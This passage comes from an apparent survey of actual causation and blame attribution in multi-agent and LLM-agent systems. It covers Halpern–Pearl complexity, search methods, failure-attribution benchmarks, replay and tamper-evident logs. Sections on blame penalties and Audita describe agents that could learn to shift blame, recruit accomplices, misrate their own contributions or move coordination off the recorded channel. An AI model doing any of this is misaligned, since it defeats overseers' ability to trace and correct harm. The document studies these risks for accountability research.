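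Errors also matter less in training, where a method averages many estimates and unbiased errors tend to cancel. A court that has to divide $60,000 decides only once, so its errors can't cancel in this way. Triantafyllou and colleagues make a related distinction in their work on blame, where their goal is to evaluate agents' contributions fairly and interpretably, not to help the agents learn.

Investigators may still have reason to borrow from training. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists credit assignment among the traditions closely related to its work on attributing contributions. An investigator could use Chen and colleagues' procedure to replace one message in a failed run and see what follows, but would need to restore the random seeds and everything outside the text. Zhang notes that feeding a model the same text again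 does not restore its exact internal state, let alone the state of the outside world.

### Training an agent not to cause harm

One can also use causation to train agents. *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments* (2024) suggests that identifying harms an agent caused, such as an injury to a person, could help check and enforce its good behavior.

Herlau (2022), in *Moral reinforcement learning using actual causation*, tried this on a small example. Albert wants to camp in a dry forest. He gets a reward of 10 for camping at a safe site and 20 for camping at an unsafe one, but camping at the unsafe site burns the forest down. The penalty when the forest burns is 100, and a pyromaniac will eventually burn it down even if Albert doesn't. Albert's total is therefore −90 if he camps safely and −80 if he camps unsafely, so an ordinary learner starts the fire. A difference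 reward would not help, because Albert's choice does not affect whether the forest burns.

Herlau's method needs a causal model from the designer. After a fire, it finds the actual causes and calculates how far the agent is to blame for each:

blame = 1 − T / T⁺

T is the expected number of steps until the causal event, given what the agent did. T⁺ is the highest that number could have been if the agent had tried to delay the event. The method carries T⁺ forward from earlier steps, so an agent remains to blame for a bad action until it returns to a safe situation, even if it behaves well in the meantime. The penalty for the fire is 100 times the agent's highest blame for any one cause.

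The agent learned to camp safely. Its average return in the original rewards was −90.0, compared with −80.0 for the ordinary learner. The agent's blame was 0.989 for its own unsafe campfire and 0.002 for the pyromaniac's fire. In training, camping unsafely was therefore worth about 20 − 98.9 = −78.9, and camping safely about 10 − 0.2 = 9.8. When the agent's actions took effect only 70 percent of the time, its blame for the campfire fell to 0.741, but it still usually camped safely.

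Herlau uses the original Halpern–Pearl definition and expects other definitions to make little practical difference. The experiment does not test the hardest kind of case, in which Albert and the pyromaniac both light fires, because Albert's fire ends the episode before the pyromaniac can act. In that case, the modified definition would make them only a joint cause, like A and B in version 1.

The formula also ignores duties. Under it, if Albert could have delayed the pyromaniac by calling the police, he would be to blame for not calling, whether or not that was his job. Because blame depends on time, an agent could also reduce its penalty by choosing a slower way to cause harm. Herlau does not claim that morality is only about not causing harm, and suggests adding intention in future work.

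### Agents that learn from their own blame scores

Suppose we train A in version 1 with its degree of responsibility as a penalty. A's penalty is 1/2 if it opens its valve while B's is open too, and 0 if it keeps its valve shut. Unlike with a difference reward, A then learns to keep its valve shut even if B always opens its own. If B learns from the same kind of penalty, the overflows stop.

If B is a fixed machine that always opens its valve, A's restraint doesn't stop the tank from overflowing. If the plant gains 0.1 from A's water, A's restraint also loses that gain. Albert similarly gives up the easier campsite without saving the forest. A designer may want an agent to refuse to take part in harm whatever others do, but should expect this to lower the team's total reward in some cases.

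Blame penalties can also encourage agents to recruit accomplices. An accomplice lowers both A's degree of responsibility and its Shapley share, so an agent that can send messages could learn to do this. Performance monotonicity would not prevent it, because that property covers changes in an agent's own policy while the other agents' policies stay fixed.

Agents that help calculate the scores have a more direct opportunity to shift blame. In a second method from Li and colleagues, the Thinker and the Solver each rate their own contribution and their partner's. If the answer is wrong, the agent with the higher combined rating generally gets the larger penalty. If training also affects how the agents give ratings, an agent that expects to fail could gain by rating its partner high and itself low. Li and colleagues limit this problem by letting an external check of the answer determine most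 of the reward. The method's accuracy was often close to that of a shared reward, but accuracy does not show whether the agents learned to shift blame.

An operator who trains agents on a blame score should therefore not rely on that score alone to judge their behavior, because an agent with a low score may have learned to avoid blame without learning to avoid harm.

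## Computing causes and shares in long episodes

All of these methods change actions and rerun the episode, which is easy in the tank example, which has only three decisions. Suppose instead that three agents each choose among four actions at each of ten steps. Their 30 choices allow 4^30, or about 10^18, joint sequences of actions. A computer that reran a million episodes per second would need more than 36,000 years to try them all.

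An investigator who changes at most four of the 30 actions has only about 2.3 million sequences to try, which would take the same computer less than three seconds. But that search would miss any cause that involves more than four actions.

### How hard it is to check a cause

Computer scientists classify problems by how fast the computing time grows with the size of the input. If it grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, the problem takes polynomial time, which is usually practical. For problems in the class NP, a computer can check a proposed answer in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find an answer that fast for every problem in the class.

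Halpern proves that checking whether a single action was a cause under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and as hard as any problem in NP. Someone who claims that A's opening was a cause can name the alternative action and the variables to hold fixed, and one rerun is enough to check the claim. Without those details, an investigator with 30 other variables may have to try about a billion sets of variables to hold fixed. If the candidate cause is a set of actions, the investigator also has to rule out every smaller set of those actions.

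The 2001 and 2005 definitions are generally harder to apply. They require the outcome to persist under many further changes, so even checking a proposed contingency can take a long search. Problems of this kind form the class Σ₂ᴾ. Aleksandrowicz, Chockler and colleagues prove the complexity results for the 2005 definition in *The Computational Complexity of Structure-Based Causality* (2014), which also reports the results Eiter and Lukasiewicz proved for the 2001 definition in 2002.

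| Definition | Checking one action | Checking a set of actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | unnecessary, because causes are always single |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete: a Σ₂ᴾ search plus an equally hard search for counterexamples |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete: an NP search plus an equally hard search for counterexamples |

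The modified definition loses some of this advantage when it is used to assign responsibility. In *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017) prove that checking whether an action is *part* of a cause is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under that definition, and so is checking whether its degree of responsibility is at least 1/k. This problem arises with overdetermined harms such as version 1, where A's opening is only part of a cause.

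All these results describe the worst case, and some kinds of model are much easier.

### Team plans and other easy cases

Alechina and colleagues study plans that assign tasks to agents. An agent performs a task if it intends to and earlier tasks have made the task possible. For example, a contractor can lay cables under a road only before another contractor surfaces it. The equations that model such a plan contain "and" and "or" but never "not", so they are monotone, meaning that changing an input from 0 to 1 never changes any other variable from 1 to 0.

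In a monotone model, holding other variables at their recorded values never helps to show that something was a cause. An investigator can therefore find a cause with at most one rerun per variable, after an initial check. Version 1 of the tank is monotone if we replace H with N, which equals 1 when C does nothing:

1. Set A, B and N to 0. The tank does not overflow.
2. Restore A to 1. The tank still does not overflow, so leave A at 1.
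3. Restore B to 1. The tank still does not overflow, so leave B at 1.
4. Restore N to 1. The tank overflows, so put N back to 0.

Only N remains changed, so C's inaction is a cause. If we restore N first, the method finds the joint cause formed by A and B. Finding one cause is easy, but an agent's grade depends on the best cause and witness for that agent, and there may be a great many to compare. For monotone models, checking a given cause takes polynomial time, but deciding whether an action is part of any cause, or whether its grade is at least 1/k, is NP-complete. If each task in a plan can become possible in only one way, computing the grades also takes polynomial time. In that case, all the omissions form a single cause, so with five omissions each has a grade of 1/5.

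According to *Actual causality in fault trees*, checking a cause in a fault tree takes polynomial time under the modified definition but is NP-complete under the two earlier ones.

These shortcuts do not apply to agents that react as B does in version 2. B opens its valve if A does *not*, so the model is no longer monotone.

### Solvers and beam search

For harder models, an investigator can translate the problem into a form that existing software handles well. *Efficiently Checking Actual Causality with SAT Solving* (2019) does this with SAT solvers, programs that look for true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula. Its method checks whether a given candidate is a cause in models that have no loops and only two-valued variables. Later work by Ibrahim and Pretschner used integer programming to look for the smallest cause. Both approaches need the model's full equations, so they are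 of little use to an investigator who has only a simulator.

*Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) presents methods that need only a way to rerun the episode with some variables changed or held fixed, and a score for how close each rerun came to avoiding the outcome. The basic method, a beam search, first changes one variable at a time. If a change prevents the outcome, the method records a cause. Otherwise it keeps the most promising changes, adds one more changed or held variable to each, and tries again. The number it keeps in each round is the beam size.

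A second method uses the causal diagram to search first among the variables that directly affect the outcome, then among the variables that affect those, and so on. Reyd and colleagues prove that the exact version finds all the causes under the modified definition. In a model with more than 100 variables, in which ten attackers try to steal an encryption key, it found them all in about 1.2 seconds and 60,000 reruns.

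The beam search was less reliable. On 300 small random models with 5 to 10 variables, it found exactly the right causes in 59 percent of the models with a beam size of 4, and in 83 percent with a beam size of 256. The random models had no useful score to guide the search, so it may do better where a natural score exists, such as the water level in a tank. Reyd and colleagues know of no model of a real system with established actual causes, so nobody can yet test these methods on one.

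### A search tree for agents that react

Triantafyllou and Radanovic search for causes under the definition based on information states. They use Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that explores promising moves more often than others. Each path through their tree represents a set of changes to the episode:

1. From the root, choose a time step.
2. Choose an agent.
3. Choose an action other than the one this agent would take, given the changes made so far.
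4. Either stop and evaluate the changes or go on to another change.

In version 2, the path "A shuts its valve, stop" does not prevent the overflow, because B then opens its own. The longer path "A shuts its valve, B waits, stop" does prevent it. B also waited in the episode, but its waiting counts as a change because B would otherwise open its valve once A's is shut. As before, A's opening is the cause and B's waiting is the contingency, so the path scores 1/2 for A and 0 for the others. The path "C halts the flow, stop" scores 1 for C.

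At each node, the search follows the branch with the highest value of

average score + 2√(ln N / n)

where N is the number of visits to the node and n the number of visits to the branch. The second term favors branches that the search has rarely tried. Half the weight in the average score goes to one agent's grade, with the agents taking turns from one round to the next. The other half goes to a measure of how close the changes came to preventing the outcome, such as the losing margin in a card game.

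The search also removes branches that cannot affect the result:

- If a set of changes prevents the outcome, the search drops the other alternatives for the last action in the set. That action cannot affect earlier information states, so the alternatives would give the same grades.
- It drops every larger set that contains a set already found.
- It drops paths it has already evaluated and nodes with no branches left.

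If the search finds a smaller subset of a set it has already scored, it subtracts the earlier scores from the nodes above. Each agent's final grade is the highest it received from any remaining set.

A search that stops early can make an agent's grade too low by missing a cause, or too high by reporting a set that includes an irrelevant action. Suppose the search tries "D shuts a valve on another tank and C halts the flow" before it tries C's action alone. D then has a grade of 1/2 for an irrelevant valve until the search finds the smaller set. An investigator can remove irrelevant actions by checking every smaller set inside each reported one. For a reported set of four actions with three alternatives each, this takes at most 174 reruns.

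### How well the tree search works

Triantafyllou and Radanovic tested the method on team versions of the card games Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. They compared it with random sampling, an exhaustive search of the ordinary game tree, and an exhaustive search of the new tree without pruning or scores. For each card game and hand size, they took 50 games that the agents failed to win and ran each method ten times on each. They limited the cause and contingency to four actions in total.

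With ten cards each, the tree search found the exact grades in every run within 420,000 simulated moves for Euchre and 350,000 for Spades. Completing an exhaustive search could take more than 10 billion moves for Euchre and 6.2 billion for Spades. These figures exaggerate the tree search's advantage, because an exhaustive search may also find the right grades long before it ends. Measured by how soon each method reached the right grades, the new tree without pruning or scores did better than the ordinary game tree. The full method improved on the new tree alone, typically by a smaller margin, needing about a fifth of the moves in one setting and at least 30 percent fewer in several others.

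The experimenters knew that the search had succeeded only because they had already computed the exact grades. An investigator with a new episode would see only that the grades had stopped changing, which is weaker evidence. For the largest games, the experimenters had only lower bounds on the grades, which they obtained by making agents play badly at ten chosen moves and searching only those moves. In 13-card Goofspiel, 96 percent of runs reached the lower bounds, but this does not show that the grades were right, because the exact grades may be higher.

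### When the noise is unknown

In their experiments with unknown noise, Triantafyllou and Radanovic averaged each agent's grades over ten samples of the noise, drawn with the Gumbel-Max model. With 50,000 moves per sample, the largest error in any agent's grade was at most 0.25 in more than 75 percent of runs. Grades run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.25 is large. In nine-card Goofspiel, the largest error was at most 0.15 in 86 percent of runs.

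Ten samples also give an imprecise estimate. If an agent has a grade of 1 in 30 percent of the possible contexts and 0 in the rest, the standard error of its average grade is about 0.14 with ten samples and about 0.05 with 100. If the Gumbel-Max model is wrong, more samples do not correct the resulting error.

One can also rerun each change many times, instead of holding the noise fixed, and accept the change if the outcome becomes rare enough. The result then depends on the cutoff for "rare enough", and the method cannot determine the right cutoff by itself. When Reyd and colleagues gave each variable a 10 percent chance of taking a wrong value, their method found exactly the right causes in 71 percent of cases with a cutoff of 0.30, but in only 38 percent with a cutoff of 0.15.

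### Sampling Shapley values

Computing an exact Shapley value requires a coalition value for every group of players. Three agents form eight groups, but if the players are instead the agents' 30 decisions, there are about a billion groups. The usual shortcut is to draw random orders of the players, record how much each player adds when it joins, and average the results.

In version 1 of the tank, A raises the group's value in one order out of six, so A's true share of the $60,000 bill is $10,000. With 100 random orders, the estimate of A's share has a standard error of about 0.037 of the bill, or $2,200. With 10,000 orders, the standard error is about $220. The estimated shares always add up to the whole bill because the shares in each order do, so sampling error moves money from one agent to another.

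If a player can add anything from 0 to 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of orders that guarantees an error of at most ε for that player with probability 1 − δ:

m ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For 95 percent confidence, 738 orders are enough for an error of 0.05 and 18,445 for an error of 0.01. The number of orders doesn't depend on how many players there are, although each order takes longer with more players.

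The formula assumes that the coalition values are correct. If a group's value depends on the best policies it could have followed, a weak search for those policies will underestimate what some groups could have prevented, and drawing more orders will not correct that.

### What to search and what to report

Limiting the size of causes saves the most computation, but a limited search can miss overdetermination. In the 11–0 election, a search limited to four changes would find no cause among the votes, because six voters must switch to change the result. In the small random models of Reyd and colleagues, a limit of two changed or held variables gave exactly the right causes in 56 percent of the models, and limits of three and five did so in 76 and 95 percent. A sensible approach is to raise the limit until the computing budget runs out and report the largest size searched completely.

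Leaving out actions that could not have affected the outcome also shortens the search. If only 12 of the 30 actions could have affected the overflow, the search over at most four changes shrinks from 2.3 million sequences to about 47,000. An action can affect the outcome through another agent's sensor or a message, so the investigator has to include those links. Keeping a doubtful link is safer than removing it. Reyd and colleagues' exact method still found every cause when they added false links to the causal diagram, though it needed more reruns. When they removed up to one true link per variable, the method gave the right causes in only 40 percent of the models.

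The report should list the number of reruns, the size limit, and the actions left out. These details matter most when an investigator claims that an action was *not* part of any cause, because nobody can check that claim without repeating the search. If the claim is that A's opening was a cause, A's lawyer can rerun the witness and look for a smaller one. For B's action, the investigator may be able to say only that it was not part of any cause of up to four actions.

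If the policies or the noise are estimates, a range is more informative than an average. Alechina and colleagues describe a road project in which one contractor skips both a preparatory task and the surfacing, so a second contractor cannot lay the cables. An investigator cannot tell from the record whether the second contractor would have done the work. Its degree of responsibility is 0 if it would have and 1/3 if not, while the first contractor's is 1 or 2/3 respectively. They suggest presuming that agents intended to do their tasks unless there is evidence against it, which clears the second contractor. The investigator can follow that presumption and still report the second contractor's range of 0 to 1/3. To divide a bill, the investigator can use Blackstone-consistent shares.

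## Attributing failures in teams of language-model agents

When a team of language-model agents fails at a task, its developers usually have a long text log and a wrong answer. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced Who&When, a benchmark for finding the agent that caused a failure. It contains 184 logs of failed runs. According to *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (2026), 126 of the logs come from teams designed by a program and 58 from a team built by people, and experts labelled the logs in several rounds until they agreed.

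Each label gives the responsible agent and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Agent accuracy is the share of logs in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the exact step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that agent accuracy is coarser than step accuracy. An agent may take many steps in one log, so a method can pick the wrong step and still identify the right agent.

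Looking for a decisive step amounts to applying the but-for test to one action at a time. If the plant had no supervisor, version 1 of the tank would have no decisive step. A benchmark that requires exactly one answer for each log cannot represent this case.

Benchmarks also differ in which step they label. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) asked annotators for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. In the earlier example where A skipped the water-level check and B then switched off the alarm, Who&When's definition selects A's step and the other definition selects B's. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* accepts that one failure can have several plausible attributions, and its 289 expert-annotated cases allow for more than one.

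### Scores since 2025

The best early accuracies on Who&When were 53.5 percent for identifying the agent responsible for a failure and 14.2 percent for identifying the step where the error occurred. All the methods used a language model as a judge. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly split the log in two and kept the half it judged to contain the error.

Step accuracy has since risen a great deal. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports accuracy of 72.3 percent for agents and 50.0 percent for steps. Its method filters out irrelevant parts of the log before a judge reads it. *BLADE* (2026) reports 66.8 percent for agents and 57.6 percent for steps, averaged over five sets of logs.

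It is hard to tell how much of this improvement comes from better methods. In *BLADE*'s own comparison, a judge that simply read the whole log found 52.0 percent of the decisive steps, so the new method added 5.6 points. The rest of the gap from 14.2 percent may reflect stronger models or easier logs. Published comparisons can also mix results from different conditions. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reproduces some rival results and copies others from the original papers. It also generally withholds the task's correct answer, which the benchmark supplies but an operator often would not have.

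An exact-match score also counts all wrong predictions equally, however far they are from the labelled step. *Who Broke the System?* reports that, with a small model as the judge, many predictions on the 58 logs from the hand-built team were more than 30 steps off. Predictions that far off may be worse for a developer than no prediction, though one that is two steps off can still be useful.

### Trained attributors and the shortcuts they learn

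Another approach is to train a model specifically to find the decisive step. *AgenTracer* produces labeled failures automatically by replaying failed runs with corrections and by injecting faults into successful ones. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) reports that AgenTracer's training set contains about 2,500 failures. The resulting 8-billion-parameter model beat much larger commercial models on Who&When by up to 18.18 percent.

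Some methods attribute failures without generating text. *StepFinder* (Zhu, 2026) scores each step directly. It found more decisive steps on Who&When than language-model judges did, and took 79 percent less time than the fastest of them. *ReCast* starts from a language model's internal activations, which barely distinguished decisive steps from other steps, so it trains a second network to increase the difference. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) trains its model only on 103 successful runs, so it needs no labelled failures.

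Labelled failures are scarce, so researchers often create them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) exactly replays a successful opening, injects an error at the next step, and lets the run continue. This produced 12,326 failed runs in which the location of the injected error is certain, though it can be less certain that the error caused the failure. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) labels the injected step as decisive whenever the run fails, which would be wrong if the run would have failed without the injected error.

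Injected errors can also leave traces that reveal where they are. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs from Who&When Pro in which an agent played a text game. A simple classifier that looked only at the words of each step in isolation found the error every time. GPT-4.1, which read the whole run, found 58.8 percent of the errors.

In all but one of these runs, the agent's written reasoning also stopped right after the error. Xu and Gao trained two open models on the labels, and both scored at least 99.7 percent. When they filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the trained models' scores fell by 31 to 99 points, while models without this training lost at most 9. The trained models had apparently learned to find where the reasoning stopped, which would be useless for a failure that nobody injected.

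An overall score on a mix of injected and natural failures can hide such weaknesses. On a benchmark called AFTraj, a classifier that saw one turn at a time and GPT-4.1 each found 82 of 163 errors. The classifier found 65.7 percent of the injected errors but only 20.0 percent of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1 and 54.5 percent. The natural failures also came from different kinds of task than the injected ones, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Still, an operator investigating a real failure should give more weight to the results on natural errors.

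The scoring rule can be just as misleading. In a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to identify the set of faulty agents. With partial credit, blaming every agent scored 49.2 percent, almost as much as GPT-4.1's 50.0 percent. When only the exact set counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5 percent and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7 percent.

### Running the episode again

Judges and most trained attributors predict what would have happened if a step had been different. In a replay, an investigator tests this by restoring the system to its state just before the step, changing the step, letting the agents continue, and comparing the outcome with that of an unchanged rerun.

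Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should provide evidence from an executed counterfactual or use an estimator that has been validated by replay. They describe several systems that can produce such evidence. Causal Agent Replay keeps the recorded actions before a step and lets the agent choose again from there. DoVer edits a plan or message at a saved checkpoint and resumes the run. CausalFlow replaces a step, then re-executes what follows where it can and predicts it where it can't.

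Replaying a run with one step changed can miss causes in the same way the but-for test does. In version 1 of the tank example, it identifies neither A nor B as a cause.

Replaying a run from a saved state can also go wrong if the restored system differs from the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and restored each state five times with the same random seed. The five copies always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5 percent of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20 percent of the time. The saved states did not include how far the original run had advanced through its sequence of random numbers. Once the researchers saved that too, every copy matched the original.

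The final outcome was the same in every case, so an investigator who compared only outcomes would have missed the problem. The test used a fixed sequence of actions and no language model, so it does not show how much such errors would affect a real team. Pakhomov and Nijkamp found no attribution method that reports how closely its restored runs match the originals.

Language models make exact replay harder. Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, require fixed model weights, recorded random seeds, and fixed versions of every tool and simulator. They also run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server, because a server that processes several requests together may add the same numbers in a different order. The resulting rounding differences can change the model's next word.

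A customer who uses a model on its developer's servers usually cannot control these things. The alternative is to run many replays and compare how often the harm occurs. Let f₀ be the fraction of n unchanged replays that end in harm, and f₁ the fraction of n replays that do so with the suspected cause removed. Du and Chen report a cause only if

f₀ − f₁ ≥ δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / (2n))

Here δ is the smallest reduction in risk that matters and α is the accepted chance of a false report. With α = 0.05 and 100 replays of each kind, the last term is about 0.30. Even if δ is close to 0, removing the suspected cause must then reduce the observed frequency of harm by about 30 percentage points. With 1,000 replays of each kind, 9 points are enough.

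These replays draw new noise each time, so they estimate an average effect, as the reruns used in training do. Du and Chen also report how closely the replayed actions match the recorded ones, which helps an investigator notice if the replayed system has drifted from the original. Even when the actions match closely, the replay does not recover the noise of the original episode.

### How Audita reaches a verdict

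Audita combines replay with a graded definition of causation and a record that is hard to falsify. It has five parts:

1. **Signed record.** Each agent signs its messages. A message lists the earlier messages it acts on and the effect it is supposed to have. A recorder regularly seals the messages with a cryptographic fingerprint, which no longer matches if anyone alters them.
2. **Production check.** Audita discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
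3. **Grading.** It looks for causes among the remaining commands, using the modified Halpern–Pearl definition. Each agent's grade is the highest value of 1/(number of actions in the cause + number held fixed).
4. **Replay.** It reruns the episode without each proposed cause and reports the cause only if the risk of harm falls far enough.
5. **Duty test.** It checks separately whether each agent broke a duty that somebody registered in advance. Only an agent that broke a duty and also has a positive grade is at fault.

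In version 1 of the tank, A and B form a joint cause, and each has responsibility 1/2. C has responsibility 1 if it had a registered duty to halt the flow. If C had no such duty, the model has no variable for its inaction. If A's water fills the tank before B's arrives, the production check discards B's command and A has responsibility 1.

An agent that only passes on a command can also get a grade of 1, because the harm would not have happened if it had refused. Audita labels such an agent a conduit and finds it at fault only if passing on the command broke a duty.

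Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of language models solving grade-school mathematics problems. A planner set out the approach, three solvers worked in parallel, an aggregator combined their answers, and a verifier checked the result. They injected faults and created three collections of 480 cases each. Du and Chen also built CulpaBench, a benchmark of simulated robot accidents in a factory. The table shows each method's responsibility error, which measures how far its grades were from those Du and Chen treat as correct.

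| Method | Mathematics team | CulpaBench, average of five kinds of accident |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, whole log at once | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Replay with one step changed | 0.408 | 0.433 |
| Shapley value | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without the duty test | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita, full version | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without access to the correct answers | 0.159 | not reported |

In nearly all the mathematics failures, both a solver and the aggregator were causes. The solver made a mistake, and the aggregator would have prevented the failure if it had done its duty. Du and Chen give the proportion as 95 to 98 percent, but their counts of 56 of 57, 43 of 47 and 39 of 41 come to 98, 91 and 95 percent. A label that names one culprit therefore leaves out a cause in almost every case. But the proportion depends on the team's design, because a team without an aggregator assigned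 this duty would have produced fewer joint cases.

Du and Chen see signs of the same problem in Who&When. In 58.7 percent of its logs, an agent whose role was to verify or coordinate stayed silent through the decisive error, and the label identifies a different agent. They inferred these duties from the agents' roles, so some of the agents may have had no chance to notice the error.

CulpaBench also includes 300 accidents that no agent caused. Audita blamed no agent for any of them, but the language-model judge named a culprit every time, in all three formats, even though the prompt allowed the answer "NONE". The main model in these experiments was Qwen2.5-72B, an open model now well behind the best ones, so current judges may do better. Anyone who uses a judge should still test it first on harmless logs and on accidents without a culprit.

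In another 74 incidents, a robot struck a worker during maintenance because nobody had issued the required order to halt. Audita identified the omission each time. The judges blamed an innocent agent in 67 to 100 percent of runs, unless the prompt listed the silent agent as a candidate.

### How much Audita's results prove

Du and Chen computed the correct grades for CulpaBench with separate code, so an error of 0 is good evidence that Audita calculates what they intended. But their standard of correctness uses the same grades and duties as Audita, so the error of 0 is not independent evidence that these are the right grades.

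The standard also puts rival methods at a disadvantage. Suppose all three agents in version 1 of the tank broke their duties. The correct grades would be 1/2, 1/2 and 1. The Shapley shares are 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, so even an exact Shapley calculation would be off by 1/3 for each agent. Part of the difference in the table therefore comes from comparing shares with degrees of responsibility, which measure different things.

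Without the duty test, Audita's error on the mathematics team is 0.408, the same as for replay with one step changed. Its whole advantage over replay there comes from using the duties that also determine the correct answers. A fairer comparison would give replay and the Shapley value the same duty test. On the smallest model tested, Qwen2.5-7B, the Shapley value was more accurate than Audita, with an error of 0.041 compared with 0.111.

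The duties also explain why Audita did slightly better without access to the correct answers. With the answers, it found solvers at fault for honest mistakes, but under Du and Chen's standard, a solver that follows all its duties is not at fault even if it gets the problem wrong. A developer who wants to know which solver to retrain would probably prefer the version with the answers, because it catches honest mistakes.

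Audita has a clearer advantage where it has better evidence. Two kinds of accident in CulpaBench leave identical transcripts. In one, two commands both reach the robots and each is enough to cause the accident. In the other, a safety lock stops the second command from having any effect. No method that reads only the transcript can tell them apart, but Audita's record includes what each command did. A judge with access to the same record might distinguish them too.

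The advantage disappears when the only evidence is a log that nobody can rerun. Du and Chen tested a reduced version of Audita on Who&When, where it identified 40.8 percent of the agents and 32.1 percent of the steps responsible for the failures. Judges based on the same model identified 41 to 51 percent of the agents and 26 to 34 percent of the steps.

CulpaBench also omits the hardest cases involving agents that react to one another. To compute the correct grades, Du and Chen remove a command and any later commands that depended on it, but they don't let other agents issue new commands in response. In version 2 of the tank, B would therefore never open its valve, and A would get a grade of 1, as if B had been switched off. The examples of the assassin who checks the water and the watched bodyguard both depend on agents taking new actions when something changes, so success on CulpaBench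 is little evidence that a method can handle them.

Du and Chen based the benchmark on 42 public records of robot accidents. None was overdetermined. Whenever several things went wrong, each was necessary for the accident. Du and Chen still included overdetermination because legal and philosophical writers treat it as a hard case. The pattern in version 1 may be rare, at least in factories, and the but-for test may work more often there than the philosophical examples suggest.

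Audita's search is exhaustive, and its computing time roughly doubles with each additional candidate action. It took 0.92 seconds with 8 candidates and 62 seconds with 14. At that rate, 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

### When agents try to shift the blame

Agents can coordinate their actions so that a harm depends on a colleague who follows every rule. The colleague is then really a but-for cause of the harm, and an accurate record will show this. Du and Chen prove that signing and sealing messages cannot prevent this, because nobody has falsified anything.

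To address this, Audita reports causal involvement separately from fault. An agent is at fault only if its own signed messages, or its failure to send a required one, broke a registered duty. The test considers what the agent knew from the messages it received, but not what other agents say about it. In 600 simulated incidents of this kind, the compliant agent's degree of involvement rose to 1 every time, but Audita never found it at fault. Audita also compares the other agents' behavior with a policy declared in advance to identify which departures made the compliant agent necessary.

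The protection for compliant agents follows almost directly from the definition of fault, so the simulations mainly confirm that the software applies the definition correctly. The definition is still useful because readers could easily mistake a grade of 1 by itself for a finding of fault.

The protection depends on how well the duties are set. When Du and Chen kept the causal facts the same and changed only the standard of duty, the finding of fault changed in 69.8 percent of cases. A company that registers few duties for its own agent makes it hard to find that agent at fault. Du and Chen also prove that if agents can make mistakes while following their duties, no test based only on the record can both clear every compliant agent and catch every wrong answer that caused harm.

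### What the log has to contain

An investigator can use these methods only if the log contains the right information. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, list five conditions for a defensible audit:

- **Actions.** The log has to include enough detail to reconstruct each action. An entry that an agent queried a database is of little use without the query and the data it returned.
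- **Context.** It has to show retries, blocked attempts, approvals and handovers. An agent may have sent an email only after a policy check blocked an earlier version and a person approved the second one.
- **Policy.** It has to contain every field that a rule depends on. If a tool requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, nobody can determine whether the agent complied, however many other events the log contains.
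- **Responsibility.** It has to connect each action to the user, agent and tool behind it. If agent A delegates a task to B, a record of B's action alone hides A's part.
- **Integrity.** Investigators need a way to detect changes to the log.

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of log integrity. At the lowest, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the system only allows new entries. At the third, each entry carries a fingerprint of the one before, so changing an entry breaks the chain. At the highest, signatures allow an outsider to verify the log without trusting the system that produced it. Only two of the approaches they surveyed offered protection at either of the top two levels. Delay is probably not the main obstacle, since checking actions before execution and keeping a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds in their test.

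Du and Chen found that forged entries in an unsigned copy of their records caused an innocent agent to be blamed in all 450 attempts. With signatures, Audita rejected the forgeries and its verdict did not change.

Someone can still delete a signed entry, but the sealed record shows the investigator that it is missing and who wrote it. Suppose someone deletes B's command in version 1 of the tank. A's grade is 1/2 if B opened its valve and 1 if it did not, so Audita reports a range from 1/2 to 1, which is fairer to A than assuming the worst. In 450 tests with deleted entries, the range always included the correct grade.

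Messages outside the recorded channel are harder to deal with. When Du and Chen moved 31 percent of the agents' coordination outside that channel, 0.157 of the responsibility became invisible, although Audita did not assign anyone too much blame as a result. A signature also proves only who wrote an entry and that nobody has changed it since. If A's controller reports that its valve is shut while water is flowing through it, the log will preserve the false report, and the investigator will need a separate sensor on the pipe to detect the error.

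## From causal findings to moral and legal accountability

Suppose three separate firms run A, B and C, and the overflow in version 1 floods a neighbor's basement, causing $60,000 of damage. An investigator with a complete log and a correct model can show that A's and B's openings and C's inaction all helped to cause the flood. That finding alone does not entitle the neighbor to money from any of the firms. A court would also have to decide who owed the neighbor care, who failed to take that care, and whether a flood was the kind of harm it was supposed to prevent.

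### What a negligence claim adds

In most American states, someone who sues for negligence has to establish five things:

- **Duty:** the defendant had to take reasonable care to avoid harming people in the claimant's position.
- **Breach:** the defendant did not take that care.
- **Factual cause:** the breach helped to bring about the harm, usually on the but-for test.
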